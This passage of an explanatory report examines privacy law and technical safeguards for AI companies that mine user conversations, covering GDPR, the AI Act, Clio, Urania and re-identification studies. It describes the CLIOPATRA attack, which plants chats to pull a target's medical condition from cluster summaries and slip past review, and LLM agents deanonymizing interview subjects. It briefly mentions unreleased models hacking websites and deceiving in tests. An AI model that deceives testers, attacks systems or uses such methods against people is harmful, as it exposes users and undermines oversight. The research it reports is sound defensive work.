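Different rules apply to her brother because the company did not get the data from him. It would normally have to inform him within a month. But it probably does not know who he is, and the GDPR does not require a company to identify someone just to send a notice. There is also an exception when informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB wants authorities to apply that exception strictly in cases of web scraping. A notice could expose the brother's secret, just as a request for consent could.

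If the company relies on legitimate interests, Dana has a right to object, but she has to give reasons that relate to her particular situation. The company may refuse if it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. To explain her reasons, she might have to tell the company more about the community she is trying to leave. An unconditional opt-out of the sort the EDPB recommends would spare her this. She would also need to hear about the practice before the company writes the rule, because a later objection may change very little.

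The company would almost certainly also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk, and it lists large-scale use of sensitive data as an example. The company must describe what it plans to do, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks, and explain how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the authority before going ahead.

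Where appropriate, the company should also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. For example, it could show a proposed rule to current and former members of religious minorities. The company does not have to publish the assessment, so outsiders may never learn whether it asked anyone.

### What the AI Act requires companies to disclose

The EU's AI Act separately requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks the company to tick "yes" or "no" to show whether it used data from people's interactions with its AI models, including their prompts. The company answers a similar question about data from its other services and, if it used any, gives a general description.

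The duty covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment (training a model to behave as intended). A company that fine-tuned a general-purpose model on Dana's chat would therefore have to tick "yes". But that answer would not show how many chats the company had used, that it had sorted users by religion, or that it had written a rule about them.

If the company only put the rule in a prompt, it would not have to mention the rule in the summary, because the template excludes data that a model uses while operating, unless the model learns from it. A company could read a million chats, write a rubric based on them, put the rubric in its chatbot's prompt, and truthfully say that it had not trained on user interactions.

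Anthropic used patterns in real conversations to build synthetic training scenarios about sycophancy. The template's section on synthetic data requires a company to name the models that produced the data, but it does not clearly require the company to say that private chats supplied the patterns. A cautious company might disclose this in the space for optional comments.

The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The maximum fine for breaking the rule is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission hopes that the summaries will help people exercise their data protection rights, but they do not replace the information that the GDPR requires.

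### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. One provision would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that another would create an exception for sensitive data, including data about religion, that ends up in training sets.

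The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the first of these provisions in its April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported the provision, subject to safeguards. But on 21 October the Council agreed on a position that includes a version of it, now called Article 88bis.

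According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the text would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. People would have a right to object whatever legal basis the company used, which goes further than the present rule.

The exception for sensitive data is narrower. It covers data that remains in a training set incidentally, and a company may not collect such data on purpose. The company must delete any sensitive data it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

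These changes would help a company that writes rubrics for novices and experts, because it could cite a provision that names AI development as a possible legitimate interest. They would help the company in Dana's case much less. Using a model to label users as members of religious minorities is not incidental processing of religious data, because the group can't be formed without that information. A clearer legal basis also doesn't make a new purpose compatible with the original one.

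The privacy group noyb opposes the Council's text. It argues in *AI* that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's rights, and that the permission would cover data from decades ago, including old chats. Cornelißen's account suggests that noyb overstates the change, because the balancing test would remain. But noyb is partly concerned about how that test would work in practice. Once the law says that AI development can rely on legitimate interests, authorities may find it harder to conclude that a particular company's interest is too weak.

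Member states have other objections. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia warned that an exception for one technology would undermine the principle that the GDPR applies equally to all technologies. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position. Germany's complaints were largely about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

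None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to Ströbele Romero's report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Until the institutions agree, companies have to follow the current GDPR. Separate changes to the AI Act, also part of the Omnibus, have been in force since July 2026.

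### The United States

If Dana lived in the United States, her protection would depend much more on what the company had promised. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. No general federal rule requires a company to show that a new use of data is compatible with the old one.

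Changing the terms after people have shared their data can break this law. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, of renting out customers' information after promising not to, and of applying a revised privacy policy to data it had already collected. In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive. A company that had promised Dana to use her chats only to answer her could not safely change its policy and extract norms from her old conversations. But if its terms had always allowed it to use chats to "improve our services", the FTC would have a harder case.

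Some state laws go further. California requires companies to use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to purposes consumers would expect. It also lets people limit some uses of sensitive information, including information about religion, when a company uses it to infer characteristics about them. Virginia requires consent to process data that reveals religious beliefs, and Colorado's rules explicitly cover sensitive inferences. Dana's rights would therefore depend on where she lives and whether the company was large enough for her state's law to apply.

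The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began in the summer of 2026. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that a spokesperson had confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on privacy policies as well as security incidents, according to Axios' *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

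The FTC's investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. No public account suggests that the FTC is looking into rules written from private chats, but it has requested privacy documents and marketing materials, which could allow it to compare what the companies told users with what they did with users' conversations.

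## How systems hide individuals in aggregated conversation data

A company can promise to study conversations only in aggregate, so that its staff learn what many users have in common without reading any one person's chat. Anthropic does this with a series of imperfect safeguards, and has tested how much private information gets past them. Researchers at Google add random noise instead, which lets them prove a limit on what the results can reveal about any one conversation. Both approaches could be adapted to write rubrics, though neither company designed its system for that.

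### The layers in Clio

Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, first has Claude answer a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants the assistant to do. In the prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2024, Claude must answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. For Dana's chat, it might write, "The user asked how to tell relatives about leaving a religious community." This step is meant to remove direct identifiers, but it also discards most of Dana's story, including the letters.

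Clio then converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups answers whose numbers are close together. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person might have had a hundred conversations about the same rare problem. This aggregation threshold is meant to keep out subjects that only a few people have raised. Anthropic does not say how high it is.

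Next, Claude summarizes each cluster from a sample of the short answers instead of the chats, again with instructions to leave out anything private. In the last layer, Claude rates each summary from 1 to 5 for how closely it could identify someone, and Clio removes those that contain private information. This check is meant to catch details that the threshold cannot. If fifty members of Dana's community had discussed the same elder, their chats could clear a threshold of fifty, but the summary might still identify him.

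The rating measures how identifiable people are, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. One example in Claude's instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5, the safest score. A summary about users leaving strict religious communities would probably pass too.

When Anthropic looks for misuse, its safety teams use a version of Clio without the aggregation threshold or the final check. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised staff can see the results, which the company can link to individual accounts.

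### What the privacy tests measured

In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues ran 5,000 Claude conversations through Clio and had an automated auditor score the text at each stage. They counted text that scored 1 or 2 as private, meaning that it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of Claude's short answers were private by this measure. Almost all the cluster summaries scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

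To test the auditor, the researchers inserted fictional private details into about half of a set of real cluster summaries. The auditor classified 98% of the 1,237 examples correctly. This is good evidence that it detects names and addresses, but weaker evidence that it detects clues only a neighbour would recognise. The auditor was also Clio's last layer, so the test could not reveal a kind of clue that it consistently misses.

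The results come from a system that ran on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models. In the recent pilot with outside researchers, staff read every cluster summary before sharing it as an extra protection, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). After an outside audit, Anthropic also decided to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies.

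None of these protections formally guarantees privacy. Tamkin and colleagues write that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich textual descriptions, and they acknowledge that several layers could fail together. If Claude misses an identifying detail when it first reads the chat, it may miss it again in the summary and the final check. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from such summaries. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) add that such protections may stop working as the underlying models change.

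Hiding the conversations also makes it harder to notice when Claude has misread them. Anthropic warns researchers that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one. If asked about users' attitudes to running, for example, it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running and prefers to sit still. A question about what users expect from advice on family would carry the same risk. Anthropic's published accuracy figures don't show how often such errors occur, because they cover conversation topics, not judgments about users' emotions.

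### Thresholds and k-anonymity

An aggregation threshold resembles k-anonymity, an older standard for releasing data. A table is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their identifying details, such as age, sex and postcode, with at least k − 1 others. The equivalent rule for grouped results is to release nothing about a group with fewer than k members. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio's protection as loosely based on k-anonymity.

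The rule is easy to understand and apply, but fake accounts can defeat it, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. If k is 50, someone who controls 49 accounts could make a group with only one real user meet the threshold.

Exact numbers can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a company reports 50 users in a category, Dana deletes her account, and the next report shows 49. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows about the deletion can work out that she was in the category. Even a single report can reveal something about one conversation. In an example from Anthropic, a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, so the remaining conversation must have had high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about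 an identifiable person or group.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes the published result random, so that nobody can be sure whether a particular person's data went into it. Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with Dana's conversation in the data and once without it. Every possible result must have a similar probability in both cases. Formally,

Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ.

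Here x and x′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, M is the randomised analysis, and E is any set of results. The constant e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), controls how far the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) allows a small extra difference and is zero in the simplest version.

Suppose 50 users, including Dana, asked about leaving a religious community. Without her, the count would be 49. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random whole number, which may be negative. With ε = 1, the added number is zero 46% of the time, and each number one step further from zero is about 2.7 times less likely than the one before it.

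| Published count | Probability with Dana (true count 50) | Probability without Dana (true count 49) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| 49 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 50 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 51 | 17.0% | 6.3% |

A published count of 50 is about 2.7 times as likely if Dana is in the data as if she is not, and no other count is stronger evidence that she is. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that she was included could raise that estimate to 23% at most. The count is still useful because it is within two of the true number 93% of the time. Planting 49 fake accounts would not help an attacker much, because the noise would still hide whether there was a fiftieth user.

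Budgets add up. A company that publishes two such counts about the same people has spent ε = 2, and the limit on the ratio rises from 2.7 to 7.4. But anything the company does with the noisy results alone costs nothing more, so a language model can turn them into prose without weakening the guarantee. (The guarantee covers individuals and sets no limit on what a company may conclude about religious minorities as a whole.)

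### Conversation summaries with a guarantee

Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, produces cluster summaries with differential privacy. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation, and the system then converts the summary into numbers.

1. It places the centres of the clusters with a noisy version of k-means, because in the ordinary version one unusual conversation can pull a centre towards itself. Each conversation joins the nearest centre.
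2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
4. A model writes the cluster summary from those keywords, without seeing any conversations.

Limiting each conversation to five keywords caps how much it can change the counts, so the designers can calculate how much noise to add. The total budget is the sum of the budgets for clustering, cluster sizes and keywords. The keyword step uses its budget only once, however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to a single cluster.

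Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. In the table, the total budget includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list. Topic coverage is the share of the Clio copy's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Budget for clustering / keywords | Total ε | Topic coverage | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
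| 10 / 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 / 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 / 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 / 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Stronger privacy removed most of the detail, cutting the number of clusters from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. The judge, a language model, still chose Urania's summaries in most comparisons, perhaps because they were more concise. This is weak evidence of quality, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored their summaries separately. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The Clio copy filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The noise can also push an empty cluster over the threshold, in which case Urania picks keywords at random and summarizes conversations that never took place.

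These budgets are also much larger than the ε = 1 in Dana's example. At a total of 5, a result could be up to 148 times more likely with her conversation than without it, and at 17, up to about 24 million times. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be far smaller. Liu and colleagues tested for leakage by hiding one medical conversation among 99 others and trying to detect it from the summaries. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania (with ε = 21) and 0.58 against the Clio copy. Knop and Liu call this evidence of significantly stronger protection. But the test had only 200 runs, so such a small gap could easily be due to chance, and Liu and colleagues say that a more sophisticated attack might do better against either system.

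Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately. If Dana returned to the subject on ten evenings, the guarantee for all ten chats together would be ten times weaker, as measured by ε. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes a system that first combines everything a user has contributed and caps the total, so that the noise can hide all of that user's contributions together.

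Google has since used Urania on its own products. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses it to study what people ask the image generator Nano Banana to make or edit. The researchers could not view the images or conversations themselves.

### Analysis that staff cannot inspect

Clio and Urania restrict the output of an analysis, but the company still holds the conversations and could analyse them again differently. Google has tried to prevent this for its Recorder app, which transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that takes transcripts from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

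The phone encrypts each transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs, and only if they run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. There, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns the transcript to a topic. The system adds noise to the topic totals, and only the noisy totals reach Google's analysts. The software is open source, and outsiders can check a public log to see which versions Google has approved.

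Cheu and colleagues say that the system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data or a program's running time. They also say that the guarantee covers one upload, whereas Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as covering one user with ε = 1. Both can be true if each phone uploads only once in the period under study. The system is also limited to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch, according to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference, which is small by the standards of chatbot logs.

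Such a system would keep Dana's words from the company's staff, but it would not determine what the company may use them for. The list attached to each upload fixes the programs and the amount of noise, but the company can still change the question it asks the model. Lagzdin and Ramage present this flexibility as a strength, because the noise protects individuals whatever the question is. A company could start by counting topics and later have the model guess each user's religion, without asking users again.

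### Where a rubric pipeline would need protection

A company could add protection at each step of the rubric method of Mondal and colleagues.

| Step | Layers, as in Clio | Differential privacy, as in Urania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain why a user was pleased or annoyed | Tell the model to leave out names, places and relatives | Match each user to at most five preferences from a fixed list |
| Sort users into groups | Drop groups with too few accounts | Add noise to the size of each group |
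| Compare the groups | Require a minimum number of accounts behind each difference | Add noise to the count for each preference, and compare only the noisy counts |
| Write the rubric | Have a model check each line for identifying details | Write it from the noisy counts alone |

The layers would be fairly easy to add. The main change would be to the comparison step, where the model would have to record which users support each difference so that the company could then apply a threshold.

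Differential privacy would require a new design, because a company can add noise to a count but not to a sentence. When a model summarizes what stands out in a batch of explanations, one user's story could change the wording in ways nobody can measure in advance. The company would have to reduce the explanations to counts before any model wrote the rubric. If the company then fine-tuned a model on users' own messages, as in GPA-FT, that training would need separate protection.

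*PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) describes how such a design could select which statements to release. Its system counts the records that support each candidate statement, all of which are written without access to the private data, and adds noise to the count. It releases a statement only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold by a safety margin. This rule also addresses a problem with Urania, whose readers cannot tell how many conversations support a summary.

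However, the system can only confirm preferences that someone has already proposed. A company would not learn that some users react badly to advice about relatives unless that preference was on the list, and developers could easily overlook it. Urania partly avoids this limitation by drawing keywords from the private chats and keeping only those that enough conversations share, but it would still miss rare problems.

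### Why small groups lose most

The amount of noise is the same for small and large groups. An error of three hardly matters in a count of 5,000, but it can make a group of four look like a group of one or seven.

Testing many possible rubric lines makes this much worse, because they share one budget. Takahashi and Hiraoka give a formula for the extra support that a line needs. Let m be the number of candidate lines and β the acceptable chance of releasing a line with too little support. To have a chance of at least 1 − β of being released, a line needs

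(2m / ε) × ln(1 / 2β)

more supporters than the threshold. With ε = 1 and β = 1%, a single candidate needs about 8 extra supporters, and each of 100 candidates needs about 780. In a group of 100,000 users, 780 people are less than 1% of the group. In a group of 1,000 they are 78%.

Suppose the group behind Dana's rule has 400 members who all hold the same preference, and the threshold is half the group. If the company tests 100 candidate lines, Dana's rule has only about a 7% chance of release. Testing ten lines would reduce the margin of extra support needed to about 78 people, but the company would have to guess even more accurately which preferences to test. Takahashi and Hiraoka prove that any method with this kind of guarantee needs, in the worst case, a margin that grows in proportion to the number of lines. Other designs can do better when the statements have more structure.

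Urania's results also suggest that the losses are uneven. Between its two weakest privacy settings, the number of summaries fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which.

This could make Dana's rule worse. "Users leaving strict religious communities" is a more accurate label than "users from religious minorities", but it covers fewer people, so it is more likely to fall below a threshold or disappear in the noise. Anthropic Insights merges some clusters that are too small to release, so the published cluster may combine different activities. If a rubric pipeline did the same, Dana's chat could be grouped with those of contented believers, and the resulting rule would be worse for the devout user.

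For a group this small, asking people who have already left such communities also means the company would not have to obscure the details it is trying to learn.

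## Re-identification from summaries and rubrics

The rule in Dana's case does not name her, and several hundred chats support it. But her parents and the elder who threatened her know parts of her story. A more detailed rule, or a summary the company kept alongside it, might let one of them recognise her.

Researchers have tested how easily private details leak from cluster summaries and released transcripts. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a rubric for a group of users, so any conclusion about rubrics is an inference from these studies. The inference is stronger for rubrics that keep more detail from the original chats.

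### How a rubric could expose someone

A summary can identify people if the group it describes is too small. "Users leaving religious communities" could describe thousands of people, while "users leaving a strict community in a small Irish town" might describe three. Anthropic counts it as a privacy harm if someone can attribute a sensitive fact to the members of one recognisable local congregation, even without knowing which member it concerns. Anthropic sets no fixed minimum group size because the danger depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship.

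A model may also copy a rare phrase or example from a chat into the rule. Suppose Dana's community has its own word for people who leave, and the model includes it because many of the users wrote it. Anyone who knows the word could identify the community. It could be worse if the rule included the example of a user whose brother passed her letters after an elder threatened to cut her off, because the elder might recognise Dana and learn about the letters.

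Comparing two versions of a rubric, like comparing two counts, can hint at who supported a line, even if neither version contains numbers. If the company drops every line with fewer than 50 supporting accounts, and the line about relatives has exactly 50, including Dana's, the line will disappear from the next version if she deletes hers. Someone who knows about the deletion and has seen both versions then has a clue that she supported that line.

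The clue is weak, because lines can also appear or disappear by chance. Anthropic says two runs of its Insights tool on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each study, which makes comparisons between studies less useful to an attacker. A company that kept updating one rubric from the same growing collection of logs would lose the protection of new samples.

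Most re-identification also needs linkage, or combining the text with information from elsewhere. Anthropic assumes an attacker can use the web, social media, public records and anything else the public could reasonably obtain. This leaves out what the elder knows privately, although people close to a user may be the most likely to recognise a description and the most dangerous if they do.

An attacker would first have to see the rubric. Companies publish some specifications, and users can sometimes extract unpublished ones. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *DP-OPT* that people had already got Bing's chatbot to reveal its private instructions.

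### Working out a hidden number

Readers can sometimes recover a hidden number by subtraction, as in Anthropic's example of 100 conversations with 70% low and 29% medium frustration:

100 − 70 − 29 = 1.

The answer is exact because 1% of 100 conversations is one conversation. In a cluster of 1,000, rounding would obscure the hidden figure a little. A reported 70% could mean 695 to 704 conversations, and 29% could mean 285 to 294, leaving between 2 and 20.

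So far the reader knows only that somebody was very frustrated. If the company also reports figures for the 99 conversations in English, the reader could work out who it was.

| Frustration | All conversations | In English | Other languages, by subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Medium | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| High | Hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The one conversation in another language must be the very frustrated one. Someone who knew that Dana's chat was in the cluster and that she wrote it in Irish would learn that she had been very frustrated. A threshold of 25 would not prevent this, because the published totals for low and medium frustration are all above 25.

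Statistical offices often deal with this problem by hiding a second category. If the company had also hidden the medium figure, readers would know only that 30 conversations fell into the two hidden categories. Rubrics without counts, like those of Mondal and colleagues, avoid the subtraction problem. The problem returns if the company stores or shares counts as evidence for each line.

### Planted secrets in cluster summaries

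In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured how often rare text from conversations appears in cluster summaries. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted marked secrets ("canaries"), such as made-up email addresses, phone numbers and unique phrases, in about 60% of them. A program grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each cluster by quoting a few representative messages.

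Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries (planted secrets), 50 leaked at least one (96%). Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked (2.8%), because each summary quoted only a few messages. But the data contained so many canaries that nearly every summary included one. For a company, the 96% rate means that almost every summary was unsafe to publish, while the 2.8% rate is closer to a single user's chance of exposure.

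Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and used a filter to remove text that looked like contact details or canaries (the planted secrets). These protections reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, and no canaries were published. However, the filter included patterns made to match the canaries, which makes the result less reassuring. Mehta also applied both protections at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

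The test checked only for exact copies, so it would have missed a summary that described Dana's situation in new words. Mehta acknowledges that such descriptions can identify people. The high leak rate is also specific to summaries that quote users. Clio instead has Claude write descriptions, and the published rubrics of Mondal and colleagues give general advice. A rubric that illustrates its criteria with excerpts from real chats would be much closer to what Mehta tested.

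### Linking transcripts to real people

The transcripts that Anthropic released from its Interviewer study include 125 interviews with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to look for publications matching the research the scientists described.

A model found 24 interviews that mentioned published work. After checking the details by hand, Li identified a specific publication for six of them with very high confidence. A paper with several authors narrows the interviewee down to a small group, but some of the matches were theses or dissertations with a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

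The six interviews are a quarter of those Li searched but only 5% of all the interviews with scientists. Nobody has confirmed the matches against the participants' real names, but they were based on several details at once, such as methods, timelines and the make-up of a team. Some participants had revealed these details gradually as the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. People can reveal details in much the same way during a long chat with a helpful assistant.

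Li told Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested that it take down the transcripts and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson told Northeastern University that the company follows rigorous procedures where people expect anonymity (*Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*). Li argues that participants may have expected it here. The interviewer's script for the general workforce, a separate part of the study, included a promise that nobody would attribute participants' answers to them personally.

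A month later, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reported more matches. The researchers gave an AI agent profiles of 33 scientists from the same interviews. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from descriptions of the users' posts. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. People who link to their own profiles are probably easier to find than those who hide their identities, so 67% may be too high an estimate for most anonymous users.

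These studies used transcripts and detailed profiles, which contain far more information than a one-line rule. The closest equivalent in a rubric pipeline is the file of explanations behind the rubric. An entry saying that a user rejected family support because of an elder's threat and a brother's secret letters contains no name, but these agents search with descriptions like it. If the file leaked, an agent might find little about Dana online today. It could find more if she later wrote publicly about leaving, just as Li expects more scientists to become identifiable as their papers appear.

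### Extracting a medical history from Clio

The attacker in *CLIOPATRA* adds conversations to the data before Clio analyzes it, then reads the resulting summaries. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. For each trial, they mixed real WildChat conversations with a synthetic medical chat about one target, whose disease the attacker wanted to learn.

They assumed that the attacker:

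- knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend
- has a list of diseases the target might have
- knows which models the system uses and the minimum size of a cluster
- can open accounts and add chats to the data
- can read the published summaries.

The table shows how often an attacker who could choose not to guess named a disease for 100 targets.

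| Models running the copy of Clio | Chats analysed | Symptoms known | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65 |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17 |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26 |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2 |

With one known symptom, 98% of the answers were right in the Qwen version and all were right in the Claude version. The headline result of up to 65% comes from small open models that Anthropic does not use in Clio. The attack worked much less often with Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the system. It also became weaker as the number of chats grew, because the added chats were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's chat.

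The researchers argue that even two successes in 100 are serious, because a privacy system should protect everyone, including people with unusual cases. When the attacker named a disease, it could be confident of the answer. For comparison, a model that had to guess every target's disease from age, gender and one symptom was right 22% of the time.

Clio's final check missed the attack. When the researchers ran it on 163 summaries that had revealed a target's disease, it flagged none and gave 58% the safest possible score, on the grounds that age and gender are common information and the symptoms were generic. A similar check was 98% accurate on private details that Tamkin and colleagues planted, but this one overlooked combinations of ordinary facts. Dana's parents would also recognise her from such a combination.

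Urania, Google's differentially private system, did better. With a privacy budget of ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models. At ε = 50, the range rose to 58% to 100%. The formal guarantee is weak at budgets this large, but the noise still made many of the attacker's answers unreliable.

All the targets in these tests were fictional, so the success rates are not estimates of how many Claude users are exposed. The researchers say that a test on real medical chats would need careful ethical review.

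### The Imperial audit

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* announced the public release of cluster summaries from three outside studies in August 2026. Before publishing the summaries, the company gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with a document describing the attacks it wanted to prevent. The lab had two weeks to identify users or otherwise break the protections, and it received $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more.

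According to Anthropic, the auditors identified no one and found no violation of its privacy standard. They did link one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description kept distinctive wording from the project. They could not connect the project to any particular user, and Anthropic did not regard the link as a privacy harm.

The audit is evidence that a skilled reader with a modest budget could not easily identify people from this release. It is not a complete test of Clio, because the lab saw only summaries that Anthropic staff had already reviewed by hand. The details also come from Anthropic, and the lab does not appear to have published its own report.

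The link to the software project is still relevant to rubrics, because it shows that distinctive wording can remain despite instructions to leave out identifying details. This does little harm when thousands of unrelated people use the same tool, but it could expose a religious community with a few hundred members. Besides raising the minimum number of users per cluster, Anthropic plans to change how Claude writes the descriptions and to try the auditors' linking method on future releases.

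### Whether planted conversations are a realistic threat

The audit did not test the kind of attack in *CLIOPATRA*. Anthropic thinks outsiders could plant conversations, but that doing so would take far more effort than the reward justifies. Outsiders do not know what question a study will address, and they learn which dates it covers only afterwards. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

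Random sampling may be the strongest of these obstacles. If a study uses one in every 100 conversations, an attacker who needed 49 planted chats in the sample would have to submit about 4,900. However many the attacker submitted, there would still be a 99% chance that the target's own chat was not in the sample. Someone like Dana would be at greater risk if she discussed the subject on several evenings, because the sample could include any of those chats.

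*CLIOPATRA* responds that outside researchers do know the question in advance, and that one of them, or an acquaintance, could plant the chats. It also points out that malicious users already send AI services large numbers of automated conversations. Anthropic's analysis covers an outsider who plants chats and a researcher who misuses a study, but not one person who does both. The timing would have allowed this, since Anthropic began working with its research partners in February 2026 and the conversations in their studies came from April and May.

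To guard against malicious researchers, Anthropic says its staff review each study's design, run it on WildChat first, and never show researchers individual conversations. The trial run could expose a suspicious question, but it would not reveal chats that someone had planted in Claude, because those chats would not be in WildChat.

*CLIOPATRA* describes a version of the attack designed to produce innocent-looking summaries. With Claude models, this version worked almost as often as the original, but the share of successfully targeted summaries that contained the target's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to 15%. A human reviewer could therefore plausibly miss the attack, but the researchers inferred this from the text of the summaries and did not report a trial with reviewers.

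In *Research highlight*, privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines takes a position between the two sides. He calls the attack a clever new version of one that experts have known about for decades. He also thinks Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because sampling and restricted access probably reduce the risk. But he objects that Anthropic originally presented Clio's design as protective without those conditions. One of them, restricted access, does not hold for the clusters Anthropic released publicly in August.

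Dana's family seems unlikely to learn about her chat through this attack. An attacker would have more reason to target a politician or a business executive. For a company's own rubrics, the risk would depend heavily on who sees the output, because planting chats achieves little if the attacker can't read the resulting text.

### Tests on texts that resemble rubrics

Hong and colleagues tested something close to a rubric, an instruction that a language model writes for handling new examples after reading labelled ones. In one test, film reviews stood in for private data. The model's instruction for sorting reviews into positive and negative included three of the reviews almost word for word, one of which was "buy the movie milk when the tv cow is free".

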